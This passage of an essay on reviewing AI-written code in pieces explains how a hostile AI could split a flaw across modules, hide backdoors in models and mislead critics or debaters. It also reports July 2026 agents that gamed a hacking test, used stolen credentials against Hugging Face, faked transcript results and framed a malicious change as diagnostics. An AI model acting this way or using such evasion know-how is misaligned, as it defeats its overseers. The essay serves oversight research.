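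An AI system could split a flaw into more parts to make a reviewer less likely to see them all, but other programmers keep changing the code, and losing any one part could break the flaw. If each part has a 95 percent chance of surviving a year of edits, independently of the others, a flaw with three parts has an 86 percent chance of surviving intact, and one with ten parts has a 60 percent chance. Shamir's secret-sharing scheme is designed to tolerate lost pieces, but a program would need additional code to use it, and the AI system would need an innocent explanation for that code.

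The parts also have to look natural, which conflicts with the randomness that secret sharing requires. *Sharing Secrets Among Friends* (1992) warns that such schemes are only as good as the random numbers they use. Suppose one share is whether a program uses strict or lenient error handling, and nine out of ten similar programs use strict handling. A reader who has the other two shares and knows how to combine them can assume "strict" and recover the secret 90 percent of the time. Truly random data would avoid this leak, but it can look out of place in source code. The XZ backdoor avoided that problem because it was disguised as test files, which nobody expects to be readable.

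This limit weakens as AI systems become more capable. Programs contain many choices that could reasonably go either way, and a more capable system could find more of them and justify its decisions more convincingly.

If a model writes the modules in separate sessions, those sessions also have to coordinate. In the one-bit scheme, the third share depends on the first two, so three sessions that each picked a share at random would produce the intended secret only half the time. For a 20-bit secret, they would succeed about once in a million attempts. A later session therefore needs to learn what the earlier ones did, from the code, notes or messages. An incident in July 2026 showed that agents can exchange such information on a large scale even when their developer intends to keep them apart.

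### Coordination among agents in July 2026

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents looking for ways to cheat found they could leave one another messages in folder names on a shared server for software packages.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have attacked mainly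 to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The agents divided up the work among themselves. One gave its notes to another agent that had the same task and more of its budget left. The second agent then sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments sent while it was active. Agents split more than 5,800 files into chunks that fitted into folder names, and others put the files back together. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help the rest.

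The agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. In Yao's model, too, parties don't have to communicate what they already have in common. Copies of a model might therefore need shorter messages to coordinate than people would.

The coordination was imperfect. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and went ahead when nobody answered. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name and set off an action it hadn't intended. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they warn that these readers may have overstated how impressive the coordination was. One OpenAI researcher said the company had also trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations, which could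 explain some of the behaviour.

The incident makes it unsafe to assume that separate sessions can't coordinate, at least when they can all write to some shared place. But it doesn't show that they can coordinate without leaving traces. The agents needed tens of thousands of messages, and investigators could later recover most of them. An AI system planting a flaw would have to coordinate its sessions much more discreetly.

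It also provides some evidence about intent. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack found that 97 had expressed interest in getting access to the scorer or information about it, and 21 in helping other agents or the group. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few considered alerting a human, but none of them did. The agents were willing to break rules to pass a test, but this doesn't show that they would weaken software that other people rely on.

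In two parts of the incident, agents came closest to planting a flaw. In one, they built altered versions of the programs they were supposed to attack, so that the specified weakness would work. They tried to get the server to deliver these in place of the originals, but the investigators never saw them succeed. In the other, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described it as temporary diagnostics. The report doesn't describe either flaw as split into parts that looked harmless on their own.

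The proposed change does show a problem with AI reviewers. The AI agent that summarized the episode for the investigators did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the episode, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern. Both agents had access to the transcript, so a lack of context doesn't explain why their messages were misleading.

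Wijk and colleagues document no case of an AI system planting a flaw spread across several pieces of an artifact. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened elsewhere, because they investigated one incident and mainly asked about the attack. Their investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

### Where the parts have to meet

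A flaw with three parts can take effect only if something combines them. In Shamir's cheque example, the signing device combines any three cards to recreate the company's key. Shamir pointed out that the device needs no protection against inspection, because it contains no secret. But anyone who inspected it would learn that it combines three cards to sign a cheque.

The equivalent in a program is a join point, the place where separated details meet and have an effect. In the libgit2 flaw, it was the line that used a packet without checking that one existed. Every distributed flaw in a program needs a join point, however capable its author, because details that never influence the same step can't jointly change what the program does.

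A reviewer at the join point knows what to ask. Someone reading the line that uses the packet only needs to ask, "Can this function report success without returning a packet?" Knowing the question makes the index problem easy, as it did with the repair manual.

Finding the right join point can still be difficult, because ordinary programs have so many. A routine that reads 200 settings when a program starts brings together more than 1.3 million groups of three settings. The author has an additional problem when a part of the flaw looks arbitrary because it normally has no effect. Some code has to give it one, and a careful reader may wonder why, though a capable author might find a plausible excuse. The author therefore can't avoid having a join point, but a reviewer may not recognise it.

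Running the program makes its parts interact even if nobody knows where they connect, which is how Freund came across the XZ backdoor. But this reveals a flaw only if it takes effect while somebody is watching. If only one of 2^64 possible inputs triggers the flaw, a million random tests have about one chance in 18 trillion of including that input.

Observers also need records that the system can't alter. In the July incident, about 7 percent of the transcripts contained false results that agents had inserted. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out having missed better-hidden ones.

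Join points help less with documents. If one clause of a contract gives the buyer 30 days to pay and another gives 45, the first person to compare them may be someone trying to enforce the contract. The join point is then the person who relies on both clauses, so reviewers can't inspect it in the text. A dishonest author could plant such a contradiction and later appeal to whichever clause was more favourable.

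### Backdoors in trained models

Inspecting a join point also requires understanding it. A programmer can follow the instructions in source code, but a trained model's behaviour comes from large numbers of learned values whose individual roles are often unclear. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest developer can exploit this in some cases.

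In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount. The model works as promised on ordinary applications, so testing its accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor.

One of the paper's backdoor constructions works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone without the key who can only submit inputs and see the results can't feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. This guarantee doesn't cover someone who examines the model's internals.

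The researchers also proved a stronger guarantee, that a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. They proved it only for two simple kinds of model, those that use random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The dishonest developer follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. They don't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model, and they don't concern source code.

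These backdoors are hard to find because the reviewer has limited computing power, even if the reviewer can see everything. In Yao's model, the difficulty comes from dividing the input between parties who have unlimited computing power but each see only part of it. Bringing all the pieces together solves any problem caused by dividing the review, but it doesn't expose the backdoor.

Some of the same researchers later looked for ways to remove backdoors without first detecting them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see. Its example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To find x + y, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three steps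 are correct about 61 percent of the time. Repeating this many times with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The method works because the program no longer receives the original question, so an attacker who has corrupted the answer to a particular question gains little. The researchers prove similar results for models when the inputs follow a suitable known distribution and the correct answers are close to one of several mathematical forms, including linear functions, polynomials and a class that contains shallow decision trees.

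For linear functions, the basic method needs no correctly labelled examples, and the number of queries it makes to the model doesn't grow with the number of variables. But it can greatly magnify small errors. With 100 variables, guaranteeing answers to within $2,000 requires a model that is usually accurate to within $1. A refined version reduces this magnification if the errors in the real-world data are harmless noise.

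The defence assumes that the attacker controls the model but not the facts it is supposed to predict. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast this with work by Christiano and others in which the attacker also chooses the facts and defence is possible only in some cases. They describe their own results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day protect real models.

It is unclear how the method could protect ordinary software. It requires a way to work out the correct answer to one question from the answers to other, random questions. Addition allows this, but knowing how a login system treats a thousand random passwords doesn't help determine whether it should accept the next one.

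## Ways to check work whose errors span several pieces

Reviewers who each see one piece can still catch errors that span several, but every method takes extra work or requires trusting somebody. They can ask one another questions or read overlapping pieces, which takes more messages or more reading. They can also get help from an AI system that has read the whole artifact, and with the right protocol they don't have to trust it. Or the overseer can stop dividing the work and rely on one reviewer who reads everything.

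### Letting reviewers ask questions

In many divided reviews, each reviewer reports to whoever decides, and nobody asks follow-up questions. Allowing questions is the remedy that takes the least extra work. It cuts the communication needed for the index problem from order n bits to about log n, and it lets reviewers follow a chain of references one step at a time. It works only if the reviewers answer honestly and somebody knows what to ask. Questions don't help much with disjointness, because its lower bound holds for any number of rounds.

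*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a way for a language model to answer questions about a text without reading it in full. A program stores the text, and the model is at first given little more than its length and opening. The model then writes code that prints passages, searches the text, or sends passages to other model calls along with a question. It sees only the start of any long output, so it has to work from short outputs. Unlike the system that Wu and colleagues used for novels, which summarized each passage once, a recursive model can return to an early passage after a later one shows that it matters.

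The table shows scores out of 100 on two tests. For the counting questions, a model must sort nearly every entry in a 131,000-token list into categories and compare the totals. For the pair questions, it must search a 32,000-token list and find every pair of users who meet some condition. "Depth" is the number of layers of further model calls the system allows.

| System | GPT-5, counting | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, counting | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
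|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Model that repeatedly summarizes what it has read | 46.0 | 0.1 | 44.1 | 0.3 |
| Recursive model, depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Recursive model, depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Recursive model, depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Recursive model, depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 scored 0.1 on the pairs, probably partly because the answers are very long lists. Working by itself, GPT-5 had to write out every pair, while the recursive model could assemble the list with code. GPT-5 can read 272,000 tokens at once, so lack of room for the text doesn't explain its score.

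At least seven of the 20 pair questions can also be answered without comparing users. One asks for all pairs of users who both have at least one entry about a number or a place. Whether a user qualifies doesn't depend on any other user, so one bit per user is enough, and a program can then list the pairs. With 200 users, 200 bits determine the answer for all 19,900 pairs. Zhang and colleagues knew that many pair questions have such a shortcut and tried to prevent it by asking for complete lists instead of counts, but this only makes the answer longer. A better test of dependency between pieces would ask which pairs of entries contradict each other.

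The results on code are more relevant to oversight. On multiple-choice questions that require combining several files of a codebase, GPT-5 scored 24 alone, partly because some of the codebases were too long for it. It scored 58 when it could explore the code with a program and 62 when it could also call other models. Most of the gain came from choosing what to read. In these tests, the model was given a question to answer, which a reviewer looking for an unknown flaw doesn't have.

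Extra layers of questions can also do harm. Qwen3-Coder often made programming errors, and Zhang and colleagues think these spread when its calls could make further calls. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, found similar harm with two other models. On shorter counting questions, Kimi K2 scored 87 alone, 60 as a recursive model of depth 1 and 55 at depth 2. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0 alone to 42 at depth 1, then fell to 34 at depth 2. When working alone, DeepSeek had found the answers but scored 0 because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format.

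Even a simple lookup got worse. Working alone, DeepSeek found a hidden number in a long text every time, in 3.6 seconds on average. At depth 1, it was right 85 percent of the time and took 89 seconds. In one attempt at depth 2, it ignored the text and listed the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics. Wang ran only 20 questions once per condition and didn't test the pairs, so the exact scores are uncertain. Still, a system probably shouldn't divide a task that one model can do alone.

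### Overlapping assignments

If reviewers read overlapping pieces, one of them may happen to get every part of an error and can then catch it without any messages. Suppose a program has 100 modules and each reviewer reads 20 of them, chosen at random. The chance that a given reviewer gets both parts of a flaw that spans two modules is

(20/100) × (19/99) ≈ 3.8%

For a flaw that spans three modules, the chance is

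(20/100) × (19/99) × (18/98) ≈ 0.7%

With 50 reviewers, the chance that at least one of them gets every part of the error is about 86 percent if the error spans two modules and 30 percent if it spans three. Raising the chance to 99 percent would take 118 reviewers for two modules and 651 for three. The 651 reviewers would read each module about 130 times on average.

A planned assignment covers pairs more efficiently. The overseer divides the modules into ten blocks of ten and gives each combination of two blocks to a different reviewer. This takes 45 reviewers, who still read 20 modules each, and at least one reviewer sees both modules in any given pair. But these reviewers cover only about 26 percent of the groups of three. To cover every group of three without giving anyone more than 20 modules, the overseer could use 17 smaller blocks and give each combination of three blocks to a different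 reviewer, which would take 680 reviewers.

A hostile author might spread a flaw over three modules. If the overseer forms the ten blocks at random after the author has finished, there is a 26 percent chance that one reviewer gets all three modules.

These figures assume that a reviewer who sees every part of a flaw notices it. If reviewers notice such flaws only half the time, the 45 reviewers catch half of the flaws that span two blocks, because only one person sees both modules. The 50 randomly assigned reviewers catch 62 percent of flaws that span two modules, because several of them may get the same pair.

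Overlap works for any kind of interaction between a few modules, even one nobody thought to look for. It helps little with a fact that depends on every part, such as whether 1,000 invoices together exceed a budget. Reviewers also have to be able to read the parts of a flaw together, which nobody can do if those parts are very long.

Reviewers may still need to exchange messages even when their pieces overlap heavily. Suppose there are three lists of accounts, each of three reviewers sees a different pair of lists, and they want to know whether any account is on all three. Sherstov's *The Multiparty Communication Complexity of Set Disjointness* proves that k reviewers who each see every list but one must exchange at least on the order of (n/4^k)^(1/4) bits to check n accounts. For three reviewers and a million accounts, that is about 11 bits, ignoring a constant factor, so this bound alone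 doesn't rule out a short exchange. Babai, Nisan and Szegedy proved a much higher bound, on the order of n/4^k, for a k-party version of the inner product. With the same numbers, that is about 16,000 bits.

### Critics who point to the clash

A critic is a person or AI system that reads the whole artifact and names the passages that clash. *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 67* (2010) describes disjointness as the "quintessential hard-to-find but easy-to-recognize problem", and a critic does the hard part by finding the overlap. In a report of 12,000 sentences, the critic can name any two sentences in 28 bits. The reviewers who hold those sentences then look them up.

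The critic doesn't have to be honest, but false alarms take up the reviewers' time. So the overseer might reward the critic only for alarms that the reviewers confirm, or limit how many it may raise.

This works for every error with a short certificate, including mismatched copies and the steps of a bad path through a program, but not for an inner product.

A critic's failure to report any errors still proves very little, and a dishonest critic may leave out an error on purpose. The overseer can plant errors to see how many the critic reports, but a dishonest critic that recognises the planted errors could report those and hide the others. A second critic helps if it misses different errors. In the earlier example of 100 reports, a report in which one checker found no contradiction still had a 10 percent chance of containing one. If a second, independent checker of the same quality also found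 nothing, the chance would fall to about 5 percent. It would probably fall by less if the two checkers were copies of one model, because they may miss the same errors.

### One prover whom nobody has to trust

A certificate that no account is on both payment lists takes n bits if Alice and Bob want to be certain. If they can toss coins and accept a tiny risk of error, an untrusted prover who has seen both lists can convince them with far fewer bits. Aaronson and Wigderson discovered how in 2008, and their protocol for the inner product takes on the order of √n log n bits, according to Aaronson's announcement, *Barriers to proving P!=NP and moving this blog*. Klauck had already proved in *Rectangle Size Bounds and Threshold Covers in Communication Complexity* (2002) that about √n bits are necessary.

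The protocol counts the positions at which both strings hold a one. A count of zero proves that the lists are disjoint, and the parity of the count gives the inner product modulo 2. The protocol does all its arithmetic modulo a large prime, as in Shamir's secret sharing.

1. Alice and Bob each write their n bits into a square grid with √n rows and √n columns.
2. For each of her columns, Alice finds the simplest polynomial that equals the column's first bit at z = 1, its second bit at z = 2, and so on. Bob does the same with his grid.
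3. The prover multiplies Alice's polynomial for each column by Bob's polynomial for the same column and adds up the products. The sum, S(z), gives the number of shared ones in row 1 at z = 1, in row 2 at z = 2, and so on. The prover sends S to Alice and Bob.
4. Alice and Bob then choose a random number r. Alice sends Bob the values of her polynomials at r, and Bob works out what S(r) should be.
5. If the prover's polynomial has a different value at r, they reject it. Otherwise, they add up its values for all the rows to get the number of shared ones.

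Suppose Alice holds 1101 and Bob holds 1011. Alice's grid has the rows 11 and 01, so her columns are 1, 0 and 1, 1, which give the polynomials 2 − z and 1. Bob's columns are 1, 1 and 0, 1, which give 1 and z − 1. Therefore

S(z) = (2 − z) × 1 + 1 × (z − 1) = 1

Each row has one shared 1, so there are two in total. A dishonest prover trying to convince Alice and Bob that there is only one might send 2 − z, which gives one for the first row and none for the second. But 2 − z equals the true value only at z = 1. If they use the prime 101 and pick r at random from 0 to 100, they catch this lie with probability 100/101.

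A false polynomial can agree with the true one at no more than 2√n − 2 points, so a false one is very unlikely to pass if the prime is large. Alice and Bob must choose r after the prover has sent the polynomial, or the prover could construct a false one that agrees with the true one at r.

For a million accounts and a 30-bit prime, the prover sends about 60,000 bits and Alice sends 30,000. Together, these are less than a tenth of the bits Alice would need to send her whole list. A lie passes about twice in a million attempts. For 1,024 accounts, the same method would take 2,850 bits, more than sending the list would.

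The reviewers have to trust each other and their own arithmetic, but not the prover. Unlike a critic, the prover can show that a list of permissions has no forbidden overlap. But the method only works when the check is an exact function of bits. It can't prove that a contract has no contradictions until somebody converts every relevant clause into entries in a grid, which may be the hardest part of the review.

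### Two debaters who know everything

If two provers compete, the reviewers need to do even less work. Suppose a program processes a photograph in 1,024 stages. Alice has the code, Bob has the configuration, and the two provers, Carol and Dave, have both. Carol claims that an odd number of stages flip the picture, so it comes out mirrored. Dave knows that the number is even.

Carol has to say whether the number of active flips is odd or even in stages 1 to 512 and in stages 513 to 1,024. To support her claim that the total is odd, she must call one half odd and the other even. The true total is even, so she is wrong about exactly one half. Dave says which one, and they repeat the process on that half. After ten rounds, they have narrowed the dispute from 1,024 stages to one, perhaps stage 305. Carol now claims that stage 305 flips the picture. Alice looks up whether the stage contains a flip,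 and Bob looks up whether it is on. Either Alice finds no flip or Bob finds that the stage is off.

In each round, Carol needs one bit to describe the first half, and Dave needs one to choose a half. The whole debate takes about 23 bits, including Carol's opening claim and the final check. Without help, Alice and Bob would need to exchange hundreds of bits. If Carol were right, a dishonest Dave would lose in the same way, because he would have to reject a true claim in every round and end up disputing a single stage that Alice and Bob could check. For disjointness, one round is enough, since the debater who claims there is an overlap has to name a shared account.

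Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how debate might work in code review. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second objects to one step, which calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can then settle the dispute by checking the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

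At least one debater must be honest and competent, and the two mustn't collude. Both must also know the whole artifact. Dave could reject the false half only because he could count the flips in either half. If the program were too long for any debater to read, the debaters would face the same problem as the reviewers.

### When nobody can find the flaw

A debater may know that a claim is false without knowing which part of it is wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this happened repeatedly when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

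They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has managed to factor. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but a dishonest debater claims that it is, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but would have to factor the number to say which, and splitting each range further doesn't help.

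The honest debater can't ask the judge to reject every argument of this kind, because some true conclusions also need long arguments in which one bad step would make the whole argument fail. A dishonest opponent can always claim that such an argument has a mistake somewhere. In both cases, the judge sees one debater defending a long argument and another who can't point to a flaw. Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool a judge, because factoring looks much harder than the primality test. But for every physics question they had studied, they found obfuscated arguments that seemed indistinguishable from honest ones.

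In their recipe for making one, the dishonest debater picks a related statement that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater asserts that the statement is true and supports the answer, then repeats this with further statements. Eventually, the debater either has a correct answer or has collected enough false statements to make a wrong answer look well supported.

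Checking random steps helps only if an argument is short or can survive a few mistakes. If an argument has 1,000 steps and a single flaw ruins it, checking ten random steps finds the flaw 1 percent of the time. If the conclusion can be false only when at least 100 steps are wrong, ten random checks of an argument for a false conclusion find an error about 65 percent of the time. Debaters can't always avoid the problem by writing out the entire argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

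The same difficulty can arise with code. Freund knew from slow logins that something was wrong before he knew which software was responsible. A debater in that position couldn't have said which half of the modules contained the cause.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve this by giving the debaters different jobs. A prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator only has to say how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks the subclaim whose estimate seems most wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. In each round, the prover gains in proportion to the error if it was right about the direction and loses if it was wrong.

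Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover has to pick one subclaim, which will probably be true, so the estimate will probably be off by only ten percentage points and the prover gains little. The estimator therefore doesn't need to find the flaw. It can still consistently maintain that the original claim is false, because it assigns probabilities to combinations of subclaims and can put all of the probability on those with exactly one false subclaim.

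For every dishonest strategy, there is provably an estimator that wins on average and needs only moderately more computation than the prover, but only if each claim has few subclaims. The estimator's computation includes a factor of q × 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten.

An honest prover is sure to do well only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't greatly change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If every subclaim has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ percent chance of changing. In their example, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. The conclusion changes only if a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

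Many claims in oversight are less stable. "None of these ten modules contains a flaw" is false if any one of ten subclaims is false, so ρ is 10. The programmer can make the claim more stable by providing overlapping tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single one. If the prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even when the claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, and suggest that people might use machine-checked proofs for arguments that depend on every step.

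For the inner product, this kind of debate is no improvement. A change in either half reverses the answer, so ρ is 2 at every halving. After ten halvings, the gap in payoff between honesty and lying is about 1/2,000, and training would need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal, about as many as ordinary debate with halves chosen at random. The method is much better suited to judging slowly growing resentment in a novel, because a few misread remarks would not change the conclusion.

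A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability wrongly. The paper is theoretical and leaves experiments with language models to future work. It guarantees only that training rewards honest answers on average, so the payoff in a single debate doesn't reliably show whether a particular program is safe.

### One reviewer for everything

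The simplest remedy is to give the whole artifact to one AI reviewer. This removes the split, so no lower bound on communication applies, and the inner product is no harder than any other count. It can also work better than dividing the text. Kimi K2 answered Wang's counting questions better alone than with any layer of further calls, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests, their recursive model consistently outperformed GPT-5 only on texts longer than about 16,000 tokens. But a model can fail at a task even when its input contains everything it needs, as GPT-5 did when it scored near zero on the pair questions.

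The overseer now has to trust completely the one reviewer who reads the whole program. That reviewer could hide a problem anywhere in it, and nobody else would have read enough to object. If ten people each read a tenth instead, a dishonest reviewer could hide only the problems in their own piece. Relying on a single reviewer is especially risky if that reviewer is the same model that wrote the program.

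An overseer can reduce the need to trust an AI reviewer that reads the whole artifact by asking it for certificates, which makes it a critic, or by having two such reviewers debate. Both methods still depend on an AI system that can read and understand the whole artifact, but they don't require every such system to be honest.

The table matches the remedies to the functions. It counts the bits that reviewers, provers and debaters exchange, but not the work of reading.

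| Function | Remedy | Bits exchanged | Who has to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, sum, equality | None needed | From one bit to order log n per reviewer | The reviewers |
| Index | Ask back | About log n | The reviewers |
| Pointer chasing, k steps | Ask back at every step | About k log n | The reviewers |
| Disjointness, to prove an overlap | Critic | About log n | The reviewers, but not the critic |
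| Disjointness, to prove there is no overlap | One prover | Order √n log n | The reviewers, but not the prover |
| Inner product | One prover | Order √n log n | The reviewers, but not the prover |
| Inner product | Two debaters | About 2 log n | The reviewers and one debater |
| Any function of two or three modules | Overlapping assignments | One bit per reviewer | Whoever reads all the modules involved |
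| Any function | One reviewer for everything | One bit | That reviewer |
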